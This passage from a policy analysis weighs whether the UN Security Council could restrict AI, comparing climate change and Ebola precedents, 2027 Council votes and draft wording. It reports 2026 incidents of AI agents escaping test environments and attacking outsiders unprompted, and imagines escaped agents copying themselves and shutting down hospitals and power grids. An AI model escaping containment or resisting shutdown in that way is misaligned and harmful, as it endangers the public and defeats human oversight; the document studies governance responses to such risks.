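Addressing a resolution to the AI system itself would make little sense. The system has no territory, assets or legal standing, so the Council could not threaten to take away anything that sanctions normally target. If people had lost control of it, a demand would be pointless by definition. The Council could instead tell states to isolate the machines running it. The power to cut communications under Article 41 of the Charter was intended for isolating governments, but it might be more useful against a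 program that spreads through networks.

Which states the Council should address could change during a single incident. Before an AI system escapes, the Council could ask a host state to restrain one developer, much as it might ask a government to restrain an arms dealer. After an escape, or once the model's weights are in circulation, it would have to ask every state to help contain the system, a situation that looks more like Ebola than climate change.

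### What is measured and what is forecast

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was founded in 1988 and has 195 member countries. Every five to seven years, its experts review thousands of scientific papers and either state their findings as fact or assign them a level of confidence. Government representatives then go through the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for governments to disown it later. Participants in the 2025 court proceedings agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science on climate change. They included the United States, as well as China, India and Russia, which had objected to the climate draft in 2021.

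The panel found that human activities had unequivocally warmed the planet, and that surface temperatures in 2011 to 2020 averaged 1.1°C above those of the late nineteenth century. Its best estimates of warming for the last two decades of this century range from 1.4°C with very low emissions to 4.4°C with very high ones. The range is wide largely because future emissions depend on what people choose to do, not because of a dispute about whether greenhouse gases warm the air.

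The risk of losing control of AI has no measured record comparable to the temperature record for climate change. Governments mostly argue about how fast the climate is changing, what it will cost and who should pay, while informed people still disagree about whether the worst outcomes from loss of control are realistic at all. Speakers at the Council's AI meetings ranged from Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, who took the danger seriously, to an American representative who dismissed talk of existential risks.

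The new UN scientific panel on AI may narrow these differences, but it has had little time. The climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, 17 years before the Council first debated climate change, whereas the Council took up AI before the AI panel existed.

The 2026 AI incidents are easier to trace to a cause than climate damage is. They have dates, victims and records, and an investigator can often reconstruct what an agent did step by step, whereas no one can trace a flood to a particular power station in the same way. The incidents are good evidence that agents can get out of test environments and attack outsiders without anyone asking them to, but much weaker evidence about whether a future system could resist every attempt to shut it down, which is what would make loss of control a catastrophe.

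The climate draft failed despite agreed science, because its opponents could accept that the planet was warming and still doubt that warming leads to conflict. Supporters of action on AI would similarly need to show how its risks lead to conflict. This is easy for military use, since armies are already using AI in war, and not much harder for misuse if the harm is a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. For loss of control, a sponsor would need to explain how an accident at a company endangers peace between states. One plausible route is that a government mistakes an escaped agent's cyberattack for a rival's and retaliates. Council members could recognise this as a path to violence, as they did with Ebola, when they feared riots and renewed civil war.

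The court's approach to uncertainty would also help sponsors. The judges held that the duty to prevent harm can arise before any harm has occurred. They weighed likelihood and severity together, so a state must do more as the harm becomes more likely or more serious. By analogy, a modest chance of a very grave loss of control could justify precautions now. The Council is free to reason differently, and a sceptical member could reply that the chance is unknown.

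### What lawyers think the Council could order

Lawyers were designing a Chapter VII response to climate change before most governments were willing to discuss one. Penny's *Climate Change and the Security Council* (2018), apparently written before the 2007 debate, sets out an unusually detailed plan. After determining that climate change was a threat, the Council would use Article 41 to require every state to pass laws cutting its greenhouse gases. It could set general targets and let governments choose how to meet them, or focus on particular industries, and it could require more of some states than of others. An Environmental Security Committee would receive national reports and help states that lacked the capacity to comply. The Council could authorise the committee to inspect a country's territory, and could impose sanctions on states that refused to cooperate. Climate treaties would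 not prevent any of this, because obligations under the Charter take priority over other agreements.

Each part of the plan has a precedent. The Council required all states to act against the financing of terrorism in Resolution 1373, adopted soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the resolution's rules came from a treaty that only four states had ratified. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council required states to have laws that keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Governments report to committees set up for both resolutions. The Council also imposed intrusive weapons inspections on Iraq in the 1990s.

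Penny also saw how the Council could avoid the problem of proving causation. Before 2001, a state that let people raise money for terrorism on its territory was unlikely to be legally responsible unless someone could link the money to a particular attack. Resolution 1373 required every state to act against such fundraising even without that link. The Council could do the same for emissions, so that nobody would have to prove which country's gases had damaged which island. But Penny did not recommend using these powers yet, because compulsion would be "premature and likely ineffective" unless states had already come to accept such measures.

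Gary Wilson, whose work on Ebola came up earlier, is more in favour of determining that climate change is a threat to the peace. *Climate Change as a 'Threat to the Peace'* suggests that the Council could restrict air travel, limit the use of resources that affect the climate or make states penalise carbon emissions. But, as with Ebola, Wilson considers sanctions a poor fit, since no state damages the climate on purpose.

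Other writers have considered smaller or less coercive measures. Scott (2019), in *Would it be useful if the UN Security Council were to Establish*, raises the idea of a climate court and says that people in the most threatened Pacific islands were already prepared to see the Council act decisively. The idea of a court has some precedent in the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, which the Council created. Conca, Thwaites and Lee (2020) interviewed experts in and around the UN and reviewed how the Council had taken up new subjects before. The proposals they collected start with modest additions to the Council's existing work, such as the climate advisers already serving in UN missions.

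Sindico (2017), in *Climate Change and Security*, disputes the premise of the more ambitious plans, arguing that climate change "per se" is no threat to peace and becomes dangerous when it combines with other causes of conflict. On that view, the Council would have no basis for a general order on emissions. Sindico suggests that the Council work with the climate treaty bodies on loss and damage, the harm that climate change does to vulnerable countries. This role is much more modest and closer to what the Council has accepted.

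### Why many doubt that it should

The main attraction of using the Council is speed, since it can bind every UN member in days, while climate negotiations take years. *The United Nations Security Council's Legislative and Enforcement Powers and Climate Change* (Boyle, Hartmann and Savaresi, 2018) examines the option for this reason. But the Council is fast because it leaves most states out of the decision, and Boyle, in *International Law-making*, questions whether an unreformed Council has the right to make such law.

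Another fear is that the Council would go beyond emission rules. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The UN Security Council as a Climate Governance Institution* uses the phrase "elephant in the room" for the worry that climate change could one day justify intervention inside a state. The Council does have many tools well short of intervention, as the article points out, but a government that distrusts the Council will focus on the strongest action it could take, as Russia did when it brought up Chapter VII in 2021.

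Experience with Resolution 1540 suggests that states do not automatically comply with compulsory rules. Although the Council adopted it unanimously, India told members in the debate beforehand that it would not accept obligations from treaties it had never signed, and several other states questioned the Council's right to legislate. More than 11 years later, 17 UN members had not submitted a first report. That is a respectable record for a global reporting system, but reporting is much easier than measures such as closing coal mines.

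### Whether limits on AI would be easier

Penny's plan might work better for frontier AI than for climate change. The Council would at first need cooperation from only a few host states, rather than from every economy. A company can halt a training run in an afternoon, perhaps at great expense, but without depriving anyone of heating. Cutting emissions on a similar scale means replacing power stations, vehicles and factories over decades.

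Opponents would also find it harder to argue that another body already handles the subject, because no treaty on frontier AI has anything like the climate convention's membership. But without such a treaty, the Council would have to write more of the rules itself than it did for Resolution 1373, much of which it borrowed from an existing treaty, and its members have little expertise in AI.

A limit is harder to define for AI than for carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a limit in tonnes tracks the harm fairly well. The nearest measure for an AI model is the amount of computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Such a figure is easy to write into a resolution,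 but it soon goes out of date because improved methods let developers get the same ability from less computation. A model below the threshold may also become dangerous once someone gives it tools and access to the internet.

The Council could address misuse by forbidding particular acts, whatever the technology, without first deciding which AI models are too powerful. Resolution 1540 already requires states to keep biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors, and that duty still applies when a terrorist gets help from a chatbot. The Council could spell out what it means for AI companies and their regulators. This is the clearest case in which the Council could issue a binding order on AI by extending an existing one.

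Military use of AI is hard to regulate. Even governments that endorse human control have not agreed on what it requires. An agreed definition would still be difficult to enforce, because an inspector looking at a drone cannot easily tell whether a person or the software approves each strike, and an army could switch from one to the other with a software update.

Limits meant to prevent loss of control would fall between these cases. Inspectors could start with large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and are difficult to hide. Once inside, they would still need a way to establish what the chips were computing, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy. Dario Amodei's request for ways to verify what a model can do therefore matters, because without them the Council could order a limit but not know whether anyone was keeping to it.

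Cheating would also undermine limits on AI more easily. The climate hardly changes if a small country secretly exceeds its emissions target, but a single secret project that produced an uncontrollable AI system could defeat the purpose of the limits. Limits on frontier AI would thus be easier to start than limits on emissions, because so few actors would have to agree, but they would need much stricter compliance to be worth having.

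The table compares the three kinds of AI risk with climate change and with the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which the Council did find to be a threat.

| | Diffuse | Agentless | Future-oriented | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes, in both sources and effects | Largely: many contributors, no attacker, but states can be responsible for failing to act | Partly: decades of measured warming, with worse harm forecast | Emission cuts in every economy, slow and costly |
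| Ebola, 2014 | No: centred on three neighbouring countries | Yes | Partly: thousands already dead, unrest forecast | Aid and known health measures, which the affected states wanted |
| AI: deliberate misuse | Increasingly, as capable models become downloadable | No, though the attacker may be hard to identify | Partly: cyberattacks now, AI-assisted biological weapons feared | National laws against particular acts, building on Resolution 1540 |
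| AI: military use | Somewhat: many armed forces, most under a government | No | Mostly not: armies already use it | Rules on human control, hard to define and to inspect |
| AI: loss of control | Not yet in its sources, but potentially in its effects | Partly: no intent, but an identifiable developer and host state | Mostly: limited incidents so far, disputed forecasts | Limits on a few developers through their host states, with little room for cheating |

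## What wording on AI could pass, and with whose votes

Before the Council could order any limit on AI, its members would have to agree on wording, and some wordings would be much easier to agree on than others. The four clauses below are hypothetical, and no government has proposed them. Each follows a text that the Council adopted or voted on: the 2011 statement on climate change, the Lake Chad paragraph, the draft that Russia vetoed in 2021 and the Ebola resolution.

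### The members in 2027

The General Assembly elected five new Council members in June 2026 for terms beginning on 1 January 2027. Austria, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe won in the first round, and Kyrgyzstan beat the Philippines after three more. Germany, which negotiated the 2011 climate statement and drafted the 2020 resolution, lost with 104 votes to Portugal's 134 and Austria's 131. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe*, Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia will stay for a second year alongside the five permanent members.

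A resolution needs nine votes. France and Britain would probably support most wording on AI. Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026) lists what the new members promised in their campaigns. Trinidad and Tobago made the effects of AI on global security one of its three priorities, Austria would support regulating new weapons technologies, and Portugal wants to work on security risks from technology. Latvia would probably join the other Europeans, bringing the total to six. The three African members (Congo, Liberia and Zimbabwe) could supply the other three votes. Nine votes therefore seem attainable even if China, Russia, the United States, Bahrain, Colombia and Kyrgyzstan all abstain.

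This count is partly guesswork, because a government that made a campaign promise about AI might not vote for a particular text. Zimbabwe is likely to be wary of sanctions and outside pressure, so sponsors seeking the African votes would probably have to leave out anything that sounded like enforcement. Supporters of a Council role have also lost allies. Of the four governments behind the December 2025 statement on AI, only France will still be a member, and South Korea, which called that year's debate, has left too.

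### A hedged statement, as in 2011

A hypothetical clause could read, "The Security Council expresses its concern that the misuse of artificial intelligence may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats to international peace and security."

This clause would commit the Council only to an opinion, unless the sponsors added a request for information like the one in 2011. The words "existing threats" partly meet Russia's demand that specialised forums take the lead, because the Council would consider AI only as part of matters it already handles. Russia also complained that France had considered only the risks of AI, and a second sentence on the benefits could address that complaint.

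The clause would do little about loss of control. If an escaped AI agent breaks into a company's computers in a peaceful country, it doesn't aggravate an existing threat, just as rising seas didn't aggravate an existing conflict in Nauru. "In the long run" would also look odd in a text about AI, because António Guterres told the Council in November 2026, according to Xinhua, that today's wars were already proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting.

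As a presidential statement, the clause would need the agreement of all 15 members. The United States could block it in private talks without casting a veto, and Kyrgyzstan or Bahrain could block it too. As a resolution, it could pass if the United States and Russia abstained, but a government that opposes a text will abstain only if its objections are fairly mild.

The presidential statement on terrorism that the Council adopted on 11 September 2026 gives some evidence of what Washington and Moscow will accept. It expressed deep concern over the growing use of new technologies for terrorist purposes, while recognising that innovation can also help counter-terrorism. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions passages on the internet and drones, but none on AI. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using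 AI, drones* quotes a passage that names artificial intelligence, but attributes it to a press statement, which is less formal, so it is uncertain whether all 15 members accepted the words "artificial intelligence" in the presidential statement. They did accept a sentence about terrorists using new technology, and a clause limited to terrorists' use of AI would go only slightly further. The broader clause above would be harder to pass, because the United States could see it as the start of the global governance it rejects.

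### One named conflict, as at Lake Chad

A hypothetical clause might read: "The Security Council recognises that the use of artificial intelligence by armed groups, among other factors, is harming the stability of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, including through drone attacks and false information, and emphasises the need for the Government and the United Nations to assess these risks."

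Congo suits this example because it will be on the Council in 2027 and already hosts one of the Council's peacekeeping missions. It could negotiate its own clause and vote on it, whereas the African states around Lake Chad could influence the 2017 text only through their neighbours on the Council. Congo would probably insist on the words "by armed groups", since its army uses drones too.

The clause would commit the Council to a view only about Congo, and it would give UN staff there a reason to find out how the armed groups are using AI. They might, for example, trace a fake recording of a UN commander and warn local leaders before a crowd attacks a base. The clause largely avoids the complaint about encroachment, because the conflict is already on the Council's agenda. It also largely avoids the American complaint about global governance, because it would not govern AI or oblige any government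 to regulate AI companies.

Wording on AI in eastern Congo would be hard to support with evidence. Drones and false stories about peacekeepers are real problems there, but many drones have a human pilot and people can spread rumours without AI, so the sponsors would need to show that AI made a difference. China made a similar point about climate change in 2021, when it called droughts and floods more direct sources of tension.

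If the clause were part of a mission's mandate, a permanent member could block it only by vetoing the whole mandate. Members usually settle disputes over wording before the vote, and the penholder, who drafts the text, has an advantage, as the American changes to the South Sudan and Abyei mandates showed. France usually drafts the texts on Congo, so the sponsors would have a better chance there. Even so, the United States might ask for "new technologies" instead of "artificial intelligence", citing the September statement on terrorism. It might also want to delete "false information", because the Trump administration regards much official work against disinformation as censorship.

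This version is the most likely of the four to pass in 2027. Security Council Report expects elected members to look more closely at how AI affects terrorism, disinformation, shipping and nuclear risks, and many of those problems already come up in crises on the Council's agenda. The Center on International Cooperation recommends including AI in the Council's work on particular countries, though it expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation of it. Those members would find the clause on Congo easier to accept because it concerns only armed groups.

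### A general risk with a report, as in 2021

A hypothetical clause could read, "The Security Council acknowledges that the misuse of advanced artificial intelligence, or the loss of human control over it, can contribute to future conflicts and poses a key risk to global peace, security and stability, and requests the Secretary-General to report on these risks within 24 months."

With this wording, the Council would accept that AI is a security risk in general, and the report would return the subject to its agenda within two years. All four experts and executives who spoke to the Council in September 2026 wanted better information about AI incidents, and a report could collect some of it. But AI changes quickly, and the models the report described might be obsolete when it appeared.

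The sponsors would also have to choose which countries the report covered. In 2021 Ireland and Niger limited theirs to places already on the Council's agenda, to reassure governments that feared being added to it. That limit would work poorly for a report on loss of control, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and neither country's AI laboratories are on the agenda. Without the limit, UN staff would report on American companies, which would give the United States a concrete reason to object.

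The clause would face most of the objections made to the climate draft. Russia could say that it duplicates the work of specialised forums and neglects the benefits of AI. Sceptics could also ask what scientific consensus supports the term "key risk", and the sponsors would have much less to cite than Ireland and Niger had for global warming. China might abstain, as it did in 2021, particularly if the text gave developing countries a larger role.

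The clause might get nine votes if the African members agree, but the United States and Russia could each veto it, and on their present positions the United States probably would. Security Council Report says the permanent members are increasingly sceptical of thematic and prevention-related agendas, so a general text on any new subject would be hard to pass.

### An emergency, as with Ebola

Suppose AI agents escape from a company's test and, over a week, shut down hospitals and power grids in Zimbabwe and two neighbouring countries. People die, looting spreads, and the three governments ask the Council for help.

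> A hypothetical clause might read, "The Security Council, determining that the unprecedented extent of the attacks by AI agents in southern Africa constitutes a threat to international peace and security, calls on all States to isolate the computers running those agents and to help the affected countries restore essential services."

This is the only one of the four clauses that contains a determination. Most lawyers would probably read it as they read the Ebola resolution, as allowing measures under Chapter VII that the Council had chosen not to take. Because the clause would name the attacks as the threat, rather than AI, members could vote for it without accepting any theory about AI in general, and the finding would no longer be needed once engineers had stopped the agents.

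The affected governments would want the resolution, and one of them would have a vote. After the deaths, members could not easily call the danger hypothetical, and the unrest would show how loss of control could lead to violence, which most accounts leave out. During a blackout in Harare, Russia would find it awkward to argue that the matter belonged in a forum on information security. In these conditions all 15 members might vote yes.

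The government of the country where the agents came from would have the strongest reason to oppose calling their attacks a threat to the peace. Unlike the Ebola outbreak, which nobody caused, the attacks would be traceable to a company, and a finding by the Council could support claims for compensation against that company or the government that failed to regulate it. If the company was American, Washington might insist on calling the attacks "likely to endanger" peace, the weaker phrase that the Council used for Covid-19. A permanent member could veto the finding even if the agents came from its own country.

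The sponsors could make agreement easier by leaving out the developer's name and thanking the host state for its cooperation. But if either China or the United States publicly blamed the other, the negotiations could take as long as those on Covid-19, which lasted more than three months, and agents that copy themselves between data centres would spread a long way in that time.

### Why the American vote matters most

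The permanent members line up differently on AI than they did on climate change in 2021.

| Permanent member | Climate draft, December 2021 | AI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Wants a global framework under the UN, with no particular task for the Council |
| France | Voted yes | Argues for a Council role and for worldwide rules |
| Russia | Vetoed | Wants specialised forums to lead and decisions by consensus |
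| United Kingdom | Co-sponsored | Wants global standards, mainly through the G20 |
| United States | Co-sponsored | Accepts dialogue but rejects global governance |

The United States has changed its position the most. Russia was the only permanent member to vote against the 2021 climate draft, but a general text on AI could draw two vetoes.

An American veto and a Russian veto have the same legal effect, but an American one would matter more in practice. If Russia blocked a text on frontier AI, other governments could adopt the same standards through the G20 or a treaty among willing states and still reach most of the leading developers. If the United States blocked it, other countries could restrict sales of American models in their own markets, but they could not inspect an American data centre or halt a training run there. China's vote is the second most important because most of the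 other leading developers are based there.

If the United States abstained and let a resolution pass, its cooperation would still matter for carrying the resolution out. The Secretary-General cannot report on an incident inside a company's network unless the company or its government discloses what happened, and a request to isolate machines has no effect if the country hosting them ignores it. Climate change was different because no single country hosted most of the sources of emissions.

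The United States also has the most to lose commercially. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would monitor AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He accepts oversight of AI but wants his own officials to do it. France may become more cautious too if its companies catch up. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron wants countries to be able to audit AI models but also says France intends to take part in the race to build them.

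An American yes vote would not be enough by itself, just as it was not enough to pass the climate draft. But it would leave Russia more isolated and might persuade China that it had little to gain from objecting.

### Where the prediction could go wrong

This forecast assumes that governments keep their present positions, so that a clause on one conflict could pass but a general one would fail. American shifts on climate change are a reason to doubt that assumption. The United States wanted a Council statement in 2011, was ready to veto a resolution in 2020, co-sponsored one in 2021 and has since been removing the words "climate change" from mandates. Its policy on AI has already reversed once, between the Council meetings of December 2024 and September 2025.

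The last three changes in the US position on climate, and the one on AI, followed a change of president. The present administration's position on AI has been steady. Michael Kratsios warned the Council against global governance in September 2026, and he had also delivered the American rejection a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about three weeks after the five newly elected members leave the Council, so sponsors who wait for the next president will face a different set of elected members.

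Trump could change his mind sooner. Several leaders of the American AI industry had called for a coordinated slowdown shortly before his speech, which makes it hard for him to keep opposing safeguards for the industry's sake. But he knew of those calls, or could easily have known, and rejected international regulation anyway.

Russia's speeches are also an unreliable guide to what it will accept. In July 2011 Russia objected to the Council's involvement in climate change, then accepted a statement about it later that day. An objection in principle may therefore be partly a bargaining position, at least when the text is weak enough. Weakening the text failed in 2021, when Ireland and Niger dropped the special representative from their draft and Russia vetoed it anyway. That draft was still much stronger than the 2011 statement, so Russia's limit may lie somewhere between the two. Relations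 between Russia and the West have worsened greatly since 2011, which may have moved that limit.

An emergency could change votes quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, a US draft that imposed duties on every state. The United States might be equally willing to use the Council if an AI system attacked American hospitals and the government needed other countries to shut down machines on their territory.

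Smaller incidents have not had that effect. The break-in at Hugging Face hit a company with a large American business, yet the United States had not softened its position two months later. An incident would probably have to kill people, or at least disrupt daily life, to change a permanent member's position. Even then, it could set the permanent members against each other, as Covid-19 did.

A new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027 and could bring AI to the Council as a possible threat to the peace. That would guarantee attention, but Ban Ki-moon's 2011 declaration on climate change did not lead the Council to determine that climate change was a threat to the peace.

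### What a veto would cost

When Russia vetoed the climate draft, no rule required it to explain itself outside the Council. In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein had proposed and the United States co-sponsored. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. The Assembly invites the Council to report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate, and the member that cast the veto can speak first. The first such debate, in June 2022, followed Chinese and Russian vetoes of further sanctions on North Korea.

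The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, but it can make the member that cast it defend the decision in front of every UN member, and it can adopt its own recommendation. After an American veto on AI, governments without a Council seat could ask why the Council should not even request a report. Many would probably do so, given how many speakers raised AI in the Assembly's 2026 general debate.

There is little sign that this publicity prevents vetoes. The United States has vetoed several drafts on Gaza since 2022, despite the debates that followed, and Security Council Report finds that members have used the veto more in recent years. A government that considers global AI governance a "globalist scheme" might welcome the debate after a veto as a chance to repeat that view.

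The resolution also applies only when a member casts a veto. Germany shelved its climate draft in 2020 because it expected a veto, and that would still not lead to an Assembly debate today. Neither would blocking a presidential statement or deleting a phrase from a mandate before the vote. Sponsors who want opponents to explain themselves in the Assembly therefore have to force a vote they expect to lose, as Ireland and Niger did.

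### Whether debate alone is enough

Some supporters of a Council role would say that its debates can matter even without a vote. They could cite the Center on International Cooperation, which argues that repeated debate helps to form customary law and makes opposing positions harder to defend, and that an idea may eventually enter a treaty. If that is right, the Council's meetings on AI are useful even though it has adopted nothing.

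Repeated debate on climate change did not make opposition too embarrassing to maintain. Council members debated the subject from 2007 to 2021, and the effort ended in a veto. Since then the United States has gone from co-sponsoring a climate resolution to deleting the term "climate change".

The reply is a little too harsh, because the debates did change some minds. Qatar, for example, doubted the Council's role in 2007 but co-sponsored the 2021 draft. The debates also made climate clauses on particular conflicts seem ordinary. But the International Court of Justice gave the most authoritative statement of what governments owe each other on climate change, at the General Assembly's request. Countries that want binding principles on AI may get further through the Assembly and the Court, where no permanent member has a veto.

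The argument about norms also fits a rule that a human must approve the use of a weapon better than it fits a determination under Article 39. Such a rule can grow out of what armies do and what governments say the law requires. A determination is a Council decision that needs nine votes and no veto, however many speeches come before it. When the Tadić judges accepted that civil wars could threaten the peace, they relied on repeated decisions by the Council, not on debates.

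Debates can also strengthen the opposition. A state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can usually claim that the rule does not bind it. Supporters of such a rule on AI give the United States a yearly opportunity to put its objection on record by inviting it to speak about AI governance.
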